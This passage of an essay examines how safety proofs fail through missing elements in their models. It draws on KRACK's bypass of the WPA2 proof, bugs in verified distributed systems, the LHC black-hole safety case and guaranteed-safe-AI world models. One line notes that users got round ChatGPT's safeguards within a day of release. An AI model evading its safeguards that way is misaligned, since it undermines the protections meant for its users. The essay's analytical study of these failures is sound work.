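Delgrange proposes that a verifier should mark such routes as uncertified until there is enough data about them. If the safety margin shrinks during operation, the verifier could reject risky changes to the policy, send the robot to collect more data or refine the model. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments. These measures would help most where the robot can recognise that it has little data, as with a rarely used route. Wind is harder to handle, because the robot could have plenty of data from calm days in the same cells where it later blows.

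The most dependable backup is one whose safety proof relies on very little of the disputed model. If the robot can lock its wheels, its safety depends only on the wheels holding against the wind and on nothing dangerous coming towards it, and no longer on the odds of a successful move. Engineers can test both assumptions separately and with a large margin. Such a backup is available only where stopping is safe. A drone in the same wind has to keep flying until it can land, and a controller that lands it needs a model of the wind.

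## The WPA2 security proof and the key reinstallation attack

Wind does not search for the conditions in which a robot will fall, but someone attacking a network does search for its weak points. Security researchers therefore seldom assign probabilities to attacks. They define everything an attacker can do and try to prove that no combination of those actions breaks the system. The result is a robust guarantee whose uncertainty set contains every strategy open to the attacker:

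> For every attacker strategy A, no run of the protocol model P against A violates the specification.

A proof of this form covers even attacks that nobody has thought of, as long as they consist of actions in the model. A well-documented attack on Wi-Fi relied on actions outside the model. In 2005, researchers published a security proof for the core of WPA2, the protocol that came to protect most Wi-Fi networks. In 2017, two other researchers found a way to read protected traffic without violating the secrecy and authentication properties that the proof had established.

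### What the 2005 proof established

When a laptop joins a Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages, called the four-way handshake, with the access point, usually a router. Both sides already share a secret, which may come from the network's password. Each sends the other a fresh random number, and both compute the same session key from the secret and the two numbers. The third message carries a group key for broadcasts, and the fourth confirms that the laptop received the third. Both sides then encrypt their traffic with the session key.

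*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) proves two main properties, authentication (a device that completes the handshake has done so with the intended partner) and secrecy (nobody else learns the session key). IEEE 802.11i is the part of the Wi-Fi standard behind WPA2, and TLS is a protocol that some networks use to set up the shared secret. The proof uses Protocol Composition Logic, which lets researchers build the proof of a complex protocol from proofs of its parts (Stanford Security Lab, *Protocol Composition Logic (PCL)*).

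Mitchell (2009), one of the co-authors, describes the attacker in this kind of proof in lecture slides as controlling the network, so it can read, withhold, delay, repeat, alter or invent messages. But the model treats cryptography as perfect, so the attacker can decrypt a message only with the right key. Within those limits, no sequence of actions, however long, gives the attacker the session key.

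The Stanford group also looked for faults in the standard, and the standards body adopted its suggested fixes. *Security Analysis and Improvements for IEEE 802.11i* identified two new ways to block connections. It also warned that implementation oversights might cause severe problems, but the flaw disclosed in 2017 was in the standard itself.

### The step missing from the model

Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, of the Belgian university KU Leuven, called their discovery the key reinstallation attack, or KRACK. It depends on the difference between knowing a key and installing it. A device installs the session key when it starts to encrypt with it, and at that moment it sets a packet counter to its starting value. The key and the counter together determine a stream of bits, k, which the device combines with the message. If the counter returns to an earlier value under the same key, two messages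 m₁ and m₂ share the same stream:

c₁ = m₁ ⊕ k, c₂ = m₂ ⊕ k, so c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂.

Here ⊕ gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. The stream cancels out, so anyone who can guess one message can read the other without learning the key.

The WPA2 standard allowed a device to install the same key twice. Radio messages often get lost, so an access point that receives no confirmation resends the third handshake message. A laptop that had already installed the key would then install it again, which reset the counter. An attacker who controls message delivery can cause this repetition. *Release the Kraken* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2018) explains that the attacker can then decrypt and replay traffic, and with some ciphers also forge it. Every WPA2 implementation was vulnerable to some variant of the attack.

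Researchers had separately proved the handshake and the main encryption protocol secure. The security argument for this type of cipher requires that the counter never repeat under one key, but the handshake proof did not establish this. An attacker could read what the laptop had encrypted with the session key even if the key stayed secret, as the handshake proof said it would.

Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, identify three simplifications in the 2005 model, each of which was enough to hide the attack:

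- It did not explicitly represent the properties of the encryption that follows the handshake.
- It included only one counter, for the group key, and claimed that this counter always increases. That is false for devices that follow the standard.
- It described each protocol as a straight line of steps and left out the transitions that reset counters.

The 2005 model therefore contained two kinds of structural error: it lacked a transition, the reinstallation of a key, and an outcome, the reuse of a counter value. The model had no variable for the session key's packet counter, so the specification could not forbid a repeated value. Adding the transition alone would not have revealed the problem, because both proved properties would still have held after the modelled laptop installed the same key twice.

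The attacker in the 2005 model could already withhold the laptop's confirmation, but this achieved nothing because the modelled laptop could not reinstall its key. More power over the network would not have helped the attacker, just as enlarging a KL ball never adds a crash that the original model rules out. A worst-case analysis has to include the ways the system can respond as well as what the attacker can do.

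*Modelling of 802.11 4-Way handshake attacks and analysis of security properties* examines whether each of several attacks on the handshake succeeded because an implementation broke a required property or because the required properties were insufficient. Insufficient properties fit KRACK better as an explanation, since laptops that followed the standard exactly were vulnerable.

### Repairing the model

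The first repairs relied on informal arguments and failed. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures in 2017, and the standards body adopted a slightly different one. A year later, the two researchers bypassed both. One attack used a power-saving feature that sends a device the current group key when it wakes up. An attacker could combine this feature's messages with ordinary handshake messages to make a device accept a new group key and then reinstall an older one. Vanhoef and Piessens also found the same weakness in two other Wi-Fi handshakes and concluded that formal modelling would help.

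Cremers and colleagues then built a much larger model and analysed it with Tamarin, a program that searches for either a proof or an attack. Seven kinds of state machine describe the two handshakes, the generation of group keys and the sleep messages. In the model, any number of laptops and access points can run any number of sessions, and the attacker can learn the shared secrets of some of them.

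The repair adds one pessimistic rule for repeated counters instead of listing the ways an attacker might exploit them. Under this rule, an attacker who obtains two different messages encrypted with the same key and counter value immediately learns the key. This is worse than what happens with some real ciphers, so a proof under the rule also covers weaker ways of exploiting a repetition, including ones that nobody has found. In this respect, the rule resembles the weight W in robust control.

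Without countermeasures, the extended model reproduces the key reinstallation attacks. Cremers and colleagues proved that, with two countermeasures, the session and group keys stay secret and the four-way handshake authenticates both sides. The first countermeasure stops a device from resetting the counter of a key it is already using, and the second requires the device to delete the group key before going to sleep. The analysis needed about 70 lemmas, and most of the two hours of computing time was spent proving that counters do not repeat.

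The secrecy guarantee covers a session key only if nobody has leaked the shared secret behind it, and group keys only if no member of the network has leaked theirs. The model also assumes, for example, that one connection never runs a four-way handshake and a group-key handshake at the same time. Cremers and colleagues believe that the standard requires this, but that is their interpretation of a text of more than 3,000 pages.

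The proof also does not cover one known problem. If a device reinstalls a group key for receiving broadcasts, an attacker may be able to replay old broadcasts to it. Such replays do not violate secrecy or authentication as the paper defines them, and Cremers and colleagues neither proved them impossible in the patched protocol nor found a way to carry them out. The proof also excludes side-channel leaks, such as timing, and mistakes in particular products, such as Kr00k, a flaw that made some Wi-Fi chips keep transmitting after a client had been disconnected.

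A repaired model should at least reproduce the past failure. This one does, and it also covers a far larger class of attacks, so it is more than a description of that one failure. The search found no other attacks on the protocol's design. However, KRACK guided the choice of what to add to the model. Earlier verification attempts had ignored counter reuse entirely. The builders of the repaired model may have ignored some other mechanism, and examining the model would not show which one.

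### Where verified software fails

Verifying actual code might leave less room for such omissions than verifying a protocol design. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested this in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, using three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several servers keep copies of the same data and must keep them consistent when machines crash or messages are lost. Each prototype had a machine-checked proof of its code. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs, none of them in the distributed protocols that the proofs covered.

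| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | The network delivers an old update twice, and the server writes it over newer data. |
| Specification | 2 | The researchers disabled the protection against carrying out a request twice, and the program still passed verification. |
| Verification tools | 3 | When the prover crashed, a build tool reported that the program was correct, even if it was not. |

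The duplicated update was a missing transition, because the algorithm assumed a reliable network but the server used a protocol that can lose or repeat packets. In another case, a server crashed because code generated from the verified program ran out of stack memory when a recovering partner had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not cover memory use, so this was a missing outcome.

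IronFleet's developers dispute that the specification has a bug. They replied that their definition of correct behaviour did not require each request to take effect exactly once, and that they knew the specification omitted this. Their program did enforce it, but a user who thought the proof covered it would have been mistaken, and a later programmer could have removed that protection without the verifier warning them.

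Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months searching specifically for protocol bugs. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs among 555 reports, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems have many more features and users. The absence of protocol bugs in the verified prototypes is still impressive, because such protocols are notoriously hard to implement. A verified component can violate a proved property only if it contains a programming error that is hidden by another error in the specification or the verifier.

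Extending a proof to cover more of a system can remove some of the remaining bugs. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components and no bugs in its connecting code. Its developers had proved, for instance, that every message fits into a network packet, an assumption that failed in both other systems. But each extension creates a new boundary with the next unverified component, down to the hardware.

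More recent experience with unverified programs supports the same conclusion. Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* (2026) examines software based on Raft, the formally specified protocol that Verdi implements. It argues that starting without such a specification would produce many more bugs, but that code is still only as sound as the assumptions of the people or language models that write it. This is weaker evidence about verified software than the 2017 study, because Antithesis sells software testing and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion, and because its examples concern the gap between a specification and unverified code.

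### Verified components under attack

The High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) provides the best-known evidence in favour of verification. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran it from 2012 to 2017 and hired a red team of professional attackers to test the results. The team could take over the original vehicles, which included a small quadcopter and an unmanned Boeing helicopter. Engineers then replaced critical software with verified components and code written in languages that rule out common memory errors. The red team had six weeks and access to the source code but failed to take control.

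On the helicopter, the red team started with full control of the Linux system that ran the camera. They could crash that system but could not break out of it or interfere with the flight. A verified kernel called seL4, the program that allocates memory and processor time, isolated it from everything else. Six weeks without a successful attack does not prove that none is possible, but the team had far more access than an enemy would normally get.

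The separation proof holds whether or not the camera software works or anyone has examined it. It therefore still holds when a model of that software has structural errors, as long as their effects can spread only through channels that the kernel controls. This makes isolation attractive for systems with parts too complex to verify. ARIA, the British research funder, has since turned towards cybersecurity.

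The remaining guarantee is that no program inside its compartment can overwrite the flight software, provided that the kernel's stated assumptions hold. One assumption is that the processor behaves as its description specifies. The proofs do not cover leaks through timing, an exclusion already listed among the assumptions when researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown in 2018. Those flaws let one program infer another's data from the timing of operations inside common processors.

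Engineers can test an assumption once they have listed it. After finding the 16 bugs, Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that repeats packets, interrupts disk writes and deliberately makes verification fail. It detects 13 of them, but because it was designed with those bugs already known, this figure does not show how well it would detect others. Before 2017, a similar toolkit for WPA2 would have needed a test for repeated key installation, and the 2005 model gave nobody a reason to write one.

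## The collider safety argument and probability reserved for a flawed model

People can't test an assumption they haven't noticed, but they can reserve some probability for the whole safety argument being wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applied this idea to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator that the physics laboratory CERN was about to start near Geneva. Written as a credal set, the idea covers almost every kind of structural error, but no improvement to the model can bring the resulting bound on risk below the reserved probability.

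### The physicists' case

In 2008, opponents of the LHC filed lawsuits in Hawaii and Europe to stop it, as Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung* reported. They feared that its collisions might create microscopic black holes that would swallow the Earth, or strangelets, which are hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets.

CERN's safety panel relied mainly on cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been striking the Earth for billions of years, some with more energy than the LHC can produce. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) multiplied the measured rate of these higher-energy impacts by the Earth's area and age and estimated that more than 3 × 10²² had occurred. The LHC's two main detectors would together record about 2 × 10¹⁷ collisions, roughly a hundred thousand times fewer.

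Like Simeone's credal set for the delivery robot, this argument can cover dangers that nobody has thought of, but only if the past cases resemble the new one. Cosmic-ray collisions differ from the LHC's in the speed of the particles they produce. A cosmic ray hits a target at rest, so any heavy new particle it produces keeps moving at great speed and may pass straight through the Earth. The LHC's beams meet head-on, so some of their products could be slow enough to stay in the Earth.

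Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, dealt with this difference for black holes in three stages:

1. A microscopic black hole should decay almost at once, in roughly 10⁻²⁷ seconds.
2. If black holes did not decay, many would carry an electric charge. Charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, and both still exist. A black hole could shed its charge only by a process that depends on the same quantum principles as the decay.
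3. If black holes were somehow both stable and neutral, their growth would depend on the distance below which extra dimensions of space make gravity stronger. If that distance is under 200 ångströms (20 nanometres), a black hole would take longer to grow dangerous inside the Earth than the Sun will last. If it is over about 15 ångströms, cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, very dense stars that astronomers know to be a billion years old or more. Every possible distance falls into at least one of these ranges.

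Wherever they were unsure of a quantity, Giddings and Mangano assumed the worst, such as a black hole growing as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in a star. The second stage of their argument becomes stronger if the first fails, because if the quantum principles behind the decay are wrong, the process that would remove the charge probably does not work either. The conclusion depends on the collision energy, and Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, reworked the analysis for a proposed machine with about seven times the LHC's design energy.

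### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord and colleagues praised this layered case but pointed out that any such conclusion is conditional. Let X be the event that the catastrophe occurs, and let A be the statement that the safety argument is sound. The catastrophe can occur either with the argument sound or with it flawed, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

By the definition of conditional probability, each term on the right is the probability of a catastrophe in that case multiplied by the probability of the case:

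P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that this is one in a billion, that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is one in a thousand. The overall probability of catastrophe, P(X), is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Even a proof that a catastrophe is impossible establishes only that P(X|A) = 0, because the proof itself could be flawed.

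The allowance for a flaw matters only when the reported risk is very low. If the report had put the risk at 10 per cent, the same allowance would hardly have changed the estimate.

#### Theory, model and calculation

To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues divide an argument into three parts. They consider the usual distinction between model and parameter uncertainty too crude because it leaves out arithmetic mistakes and failures of the background theory.

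| Part | What soundness requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | The general theory is accurate enough for the purpose. | Chemists once explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that does not exist. |
| Model | The application of the theory includes everything relevant. | The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb neglected reactions in lithium-7. It yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. |
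| Calculation | The working is correct. | NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. |

If mistakes in calculation are independent of the other two kinds, then

P(A) = P(theory) × P(model | theory) × P(calculation),

where each factor is the probability that the part is sound. Structural errors are flaws of theory or model, and so are parametric ones. A flaw of calculation is a mistake in the proof itself, like the build tool that reported success after the prover had crashed. The boundary between theory and model is not always clear. Ord and colleagues count Kelvin's age of the Earth as a failure of theory because he did not know about radioactivity, but the omission that mattered, convection, was a flaw in his model.

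#### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues based their main estimate on retractions. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research. A statistical model by Murat Cokol and co-workers suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Between 1982 and 2002, 62 per cent of retractions were for unintentional errors rather than misconduct. Ord and colleagues treat the rate as a lower bound because many serious flaws never lead to a retraction.

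Ord and colleagues based their estimate for calculations on mistakes in hospital drug charts, where a wrong number can kill a patient. Studies found errors in a median of about 5 per cent of administrations, and 15 to 40 per cent of these were dose errors, so the dose was wrong in 1 to 2 per cent of administrations. Ord and colleagues assumed that risk analysts are more careful, but not by many orders of magnitude, and estimated about one mistake per thousand simple calculations. Another study found that 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were wrong, mostly because of rounding and transcription errors.

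Small error rates add up in a long argument. For an earlier American collider called RHIC, one analysis of the risk from strangelets took about 30 steps to reach an upper bound of 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times that bound.

For the LHC, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from how many expected deaths society might accept. With 6.5 billion people alive, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths requires P(X), the probability of catastrophe, to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of catastrophe given a flaw, P(X|not A), must be below 0.15 per cent. They saw no basis for confidence that this probability was so low without a further argument, and said that the safety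 report should not settle the question.

### Replies to Ord and colleagues

Mangano heard Ord present the argument at a conference in Oxford in July 2008 and objected that one could apply a 1-in-1,000 chance of error to anything. According to Reason, Ord replied that the analysis was meant only for experiments that might end human life. A better answer, given in *Probing the Improbable*, is that dropping a pencil might destroy the world by some unknown mechanism, but so might holding on to it. Without a reason to think either is more likely, the two risks cancel out.

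The astronomer Mike Brotherton (2009) questioned the comparison with ordinary papers. He argued that physicists had checked the LHC calculations for years under hostile questioning, so the chance of an undetected error was smaller than usual, though nobody could say how small. His post also gives an example that supports Ord and colleagues. In the early 1990s, astronomers calculated odds of one in a trillion that a certain class of quasar could emit strong radio waves. In 1998, Brotherton reported five that did, and astronomers now know of hundreds.

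The physicists have the stronger argument about P(X|not A), the term that matters most. A mistake in a proof of safety does not make a collider dangerous. The LHC could destroy the Earth only if its collisions created something harmful that cosmic rays had never created, or had created without visible effect throughout the universe. RHIC's safety case did contain a flaw. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. Their corrected analysis used the rate at which planets form and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the earlier limit.

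Ord told Reason that his overall estimate for the LHC was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, this range puts P(X|not A) between 10 per cent and 0.1 per cent. The astronomical evidence makes a much lower figure plausible, but nobody can calculate it. Crease (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, distinguishes probabilities based on observed frequencies from those based on assumed principles, and thinks it folly to act on the second kind. Crease was answering a newspaper article rather than Ord and colleagues, but P(X|not A) clearly rests on assumed principles.

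Both sides agree that independent arguments help, and Ord and colleagues present the three-stage argument about black holes as a good example of how to reduce the risk of a flaw. The gain depends on how likely the stages are to fail together. If three arguments each had a 1 per cent chance of failing and were independent, the chance that all three fail would be one in a million. If they also shared an assumption with a 1-in-10,000 chance of being false, that chance would be at least 1 in 10,000.

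### The same step as a credal set

If nobody can estimate P(X|not A), a cautious analyst can replace it with its worst value, 1. Writing P₀ for the model's distribution over outcomes and ε for the probability that the argument is flawed, the analyst then considers every distribution of the form

(1 − ε) P₀ + ε Q, where Q can be any distribution at all.

The statistician Peter Huber introduced this set in 1964 to study data in which a small share of the measurements are gross errors, and statisticians call it a contamination class. It is a credal set, since any weighted average of two members is again a member. If the model gives harm a probability of p, a member gives it (1 − ε)p + εQ(harm). This is largest when Q makes harm certain, so the upper probability of harm is

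(1 − ε) p + ε.

With p = 10⁻⁹ and ε = 10⁻⁴, the upper probability is about 10⁻⁴. Reducing p to 10⁻¹² through better engineering would barely change it. No guarantee of this form can give an upper probability below ε, however good the model becomes.

In return, Q can represent missing influences, wrong causal structures and missing transitions without anyone having to identify them. It can also represent a harm that the model has no variable for, if the specification forbids something as general as "someone is hurt".

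The bound's meaning depends on how ε is interpreted. If ε describes the physical system, the true distribution must give every outcome at least 1 − ε times its probability under P₀. In the docking example, an ε of 0.03 satisfies this condition, and the set then allows the crash that the original model ruled out. Ord and colleagues instead treat ε as a degree of belief. If the argument is flawed, the true probability of harm may be 0.3 or 0.9, far outside a set with an ε of 10⁻⁴. Under this interpretation, the bound limits how strongly one should expect harm given what one knows, but not how often harm occurs.

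Contamination also does little to help choose between actions. If every option has the same ε, (1 − ε)p + ε rises with p, so the option that looks safest under the model still looks safest. A hospital that added contamination to the naive causal graph would still wrongly choose to treat no one. The decision can change only when the analyst gives one option a larger ε because it depends on a more doubtful argument, as running a collider does compared with leaving it off.

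### Many steps

An AI system or a robot acts many times, and each action may give the model another chance to be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues address this in a footnote to their paper on guaranteed safe AI. Suppose that engineers have proved, relative to the world model, that a policy satisfies its specification for n steps, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. One should then believe that the specification will hold in reality with probability at least

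(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The rule multiplies the probabilities that the model is right at each step. If the chance of error at each step is ε = 10⁻⁶, the probability that the model is right at every one of a million steps is 0.37. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes a million steps in about 28 hours. To raise the probability to 0.999 over the same number of steps, ε would have to be about one in a billion.

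The multiplication is valid if ε limits the chance of an error at each step given no earlier errors. A limit on each step's overall chance of error is not enough. Suppose exactly one of the million steps will go wrong, and each step is equally likely to be the one. Each step then has an error probability of 10⁻⁶, but the chance of completing all of them without an error is zero, not 0.37. A limit on the overall chance guarantees only that the probability of no errors is at least 1 − nε, which is also zero here.

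Suppose instead that the model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of omitting a single mechanism that acts at every step, and is otherwise right forever. The probability that it is right throughout is then 0.9999, whether for ten steps or a million. The footnote's rule remains valid with ε = 10⁻⁴, but it gives practically zero for a million steps because it allows a new error at each step. Robust planning with a rectangular uncertainty set is pessimistic for the same reason.

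Repetition still increases the risk from a persistent flaw, but only up to a limit. If the missing mechanism causes harm with probability h at each step, the probability of harm within n steps is

ε (1 − (1 − h)ⁿ).

With ε = 10⁻⁴ and h = 0.001, this probability is one in ten million after one step and about one in 16,000 after a thousand. It then levels off just below one in 10,000. Each step without harm is also some evidence that the mechanism is absent, which is not true of errors that arise independently.

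A flaw in a model is more dangerous when many systems use that model. If 10,000 robots each had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of failing, about one would fail. If their failures all depended on the same mechanism missing from the model, there would be a 1-in-10,000 chance that all of them failed, and otherwise none would. The expected number of failures is one in both cases, but only the second could be a catastrophe.

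### Where ε comes from

ε cannot be derived from the model, because P₀ assigns probabilities only to the outcomes it describes, and "P₀ is wrong" is not one of them. A larger model could include the chance that P₀ is wrong, but that model might be wrong too. Ord and colleagues likewise note that an argument can allow for a flaw in one of its parts, but allowing for a flaw in the whole requires a further argument at a higher level.

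They apply the test to their own paper and do not think this regress makes the exercise pointless. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that their method is wrong and that one should accept a reported risk of one in a billion as it stands. The remaining 10 per cent chance that the risk is really one in a million still raises the overall estimate to about one in ten million.

An estimate of ε therefore has to come from how often similar arguments have been wrong, and it depends largely on which arguments are chosen for comparison. Biomedical retractions are a poor guide to a computer-checked proof, which may contain almost no calculation errors but can still rest on a bad model. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three formally verified systems, which is a closer comparison and suggests that an ε of 10⁻⁴ is optimistic for research software.

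Philosophers of science have studied a similar problem. In 1970 Abner Shimony argued that scientists who use Bayesian methods should reserve some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, which states that none of the hypotheses under consideration is true. The difficulty comes when they try to learn from evidence E. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability of the catch-all is

ε P(E | catch-all) / (ε P(E | catch-all) + (1 − ε) P₀(E)).

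But "something else is true" implies no particular probability for any observation, so P(E | catch-all) could be anything from 0 to 1.

This ignorance can quickly overwhelm the original estimate. For example, suppose a model treats each of a robot's moves as the toss of a fair coin, and ε starts at 10⁻⁴. After 20 moves, the model gives whatever sequence has occurred a probability of about one in a million. The formula then allows the catch-all any probability from 0 to 99 per cent, even if the sequence looks entirely ordinary. A useful bound after 20 moves therefore requires restricting what the catch-all could predict.

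Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed a way to handle this in a 2016 paper, which they call open-minded Bayesianism. They represent the catch-all by a set of probability assignments and keep the relative probabilities of the explicit hypotheses separate from it. When someone thinks of a new theory, its initial probability comes out of the catch-all's share, and the ratios between the old hypotheses stay the same. Evidence can therefore still show which of the known models is best, but it can't determine the probability that any of them is right without likelihoods for the catch-all. The betting monitor doesn't need these likelihoods and can reveal that a model fits badly, but a run without an alarm doesn't provide a value for ε.

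### Penalising distance from known models

Contamination treats slight and outlandish departures from the model alike. Economists have developed a criterion that gives less weight to unlikely departures. *Structured Ambiguity and Model Misspecification* (Hansen and Sargent, 2020) distinguishes structured models, which have a scientific motivation, from unstructured ones, which are probability distributions with no theory behind them. For a government choosing a climate policy, the structured models would be the existing climate models.

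Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, derive a general version from axioms about rational choice. Let 𝒬 be the set of structured models, u(f) the utility that results from an action f, and E_p the average under a distribution p. The value of the action is

V(f) = min over all p of { E_p[u(f)] + min over q in 𝒬 of c(p, q) }.

The function c(p, q) measures how far p is from q and is zero only when they are equal. The minimisation finds a distribution under which the action turns out badly, subject to a penalty that grows with the distance from the nearest structured model. The usual choice is c(p, q) = λR(p‖q), where R is the KL divergence used in the docking example. A small λ corresponds to strong distrust of the models. As λ grows without limit, the criterion becomes the ordinary worst case over 𝒬.

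For this choice, Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020) give a formula in an earlier version of the paper that makes the criterion easy to compute. Suppose that harm has a utility of −1, anything else has a utility of 0, and the only structured model gives harm a probability of p. The penalised worst-case loss, −V, is then

L = λ ln(1 + p(e^(1/λ) − 1)).

| Probability of harm in the model | Contamination, ε = 10⁻⁴ | Penalised loss, λ = 0.1 | Penalised loss, λ = 0.05 |
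|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.0001 | 0.000002 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |

Halving λ multiplies the loss in the first row by about 9,000, so the result depends heavily on λ, which, like ε, has to come from outside the model.

The criterion does provide a guarantee that weakens gradually. Since L is the largest value of the probability of harm minus the penalty, every distribution p satisfies

probability of harm under p ≤ L + λ × (divergence of p from the nearest structured model).

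Suppose the model gives harm a probability of 10⁻⁹ but the truth is one in a thousand. The divergence is then about 0.013, and with λ = 0.1 the bound is 0.0013. An ordinary robust guarantee gives no bound when the truth is outside 𝒬. However, using this guarantee requires some limit on how far away the truth is.

A missing influence that only shifts the probabilities of known outcomes fits this scheme well, but three other kinds of structural error do not:

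- **Missing transitions.** As with KL balls, an event that every structured model rules out never affects the decision. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues build this into an axiom: if two actions have the same consequences with probability 1 under every structured model, the decision maker is indifferent between them. A collider with an emergency shutdown would then be worth no more than one without it if every structured model made the emergency impossible.
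- **Missing outcomes.** All the distributions, structured or not, cover the same list of states. Actions can lead only to consequences that the decision maker has described.
- **Wrong causal structure.** The states lie outside the decision maker's control, so any doubt about the effect of an action has to be part of their description from the start. Even then, if every structured model agrees that one of two bets is more likely to pay, the KL version of the criterion never prefers the other. A hospital whose only structured model was the naive graph would again treat no one.

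The bottom row of the table shows how much the calculated loss depends on naming an event in advance. With λ = 0.05, a harm to which the model gives one chance in a billion counts as a loss of 0.02, but one that the model rules out counts as zero. Adding a structured model that gives the event a tiny positive probability would be enough to include it, but someone has to think of the event first.

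## Guaranteed safe AI and the Safeguarded AI programme

The 2024 framework for guaranteed safe AI by Dalrymple and colleagues formally requires the world model to include every future effect that matters for safety. David Dalrymple, one of the two lead authors, also directed Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British research funder ARIA. He proposed giving the programme's world models a mathematical form close to a credal set.

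### The three parts of the framework

The framework starts from doubts about testing. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day. A long record of success is a good guide only while conditions stay the same. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without a mishap probably has a low failure rate, but that rate may rise if other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to such cars.

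Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a guarantee that rests on a model. Their framework combines a world model and a safety specification with a verifier, which computes or bounds how well the system meets the specification in that model. If the guarantee is a formal proof, a few hundred lines of code can check it, so people can rely on the proof even if they do not trust the AI system that found it.

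Under the definition, the specification must encode the risk that society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation, and the verifier must give a quantitative guarantee. The world model must cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. If feasible, it should also overapproximate them, allowing everything that can happen and possibly more.

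The condition on the world model requires the true system to lie in the uncertainty set. The verifier cannot check this because it has only the model to work with. Because the condition uses the word "relevant", a model can also meet it while omitting hazards that the specification does not mention. For example, a model of a delivery robot needs no variable for battery smoke if the specification mentions only collisions.

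### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world modelling by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the system's design. |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect. |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models. People test whether it gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature. |
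| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited. |
| 4 | Models that someone has formally verified as sound abstractions of the fundamental laws of physics. |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world. |

The Level 2 test compares the learner with existing science, so it can miss whatever scientists have missed. In 1862, a learner that gave most of its weight to Kelvin's cooling model would have passed. At Level 3, auditors can question every assumption in a model but may not notice what it leaves out. Experts looking for faults in the WPA2 standard produced the 2005 proof, but it still left out the possibility that a key could be reinstalled.

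Level 5 leaves no room for structural error, but it rules out almost any guarantee about physical harm, as does an uncertainty set that contains every probability table. It suits statements about what a program computes, such as that its output never exceeds a given value. Dalrymple and colleagues expect designers to mix levels, using rigorous models for the hardware and less rigorous ones for society.

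### Sound abstractions

Level 4 would give the strongest guarantee of the levels that use a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that physicists' best theories are completely accurate in some domains, and that quantum gravity, for example, makes no difference to today's AI systems. Engineers could prove that a system is safe according to those theories and that it never leaves the conditions in which they are reliable. But nobody can simulate a robot atom by atom, so the engineers would need a simpler model that provably omits nothing that matters.

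Let f describe how the detailed system moves between its states and g how the simpler, abstract model moves between its own. A relation a links each detailed state to the abstract states that represent it. The abstraction is sound if

f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g,

where each side reads from left to right. On the left, the detailed system takes a step and one then looks up the abstract state. On the right, one looks up the abstract state first and then lets the abstract model take a step. The symbol ⪯ means that the right side allows everything the left side can produce.

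Suppose a robot is two cells from its dock. It always moves from the far cell to the near cell, where it docks with probability 0.98 and slips onto the stairs with probability 0.02. An engineer merges the two cells into one abstract state, "corridor". A sound abstraction must allow for both cells, so from "corridor" the robot may either stay there with probability 1 or leave with the near cell's probabilities of docking and slipping.

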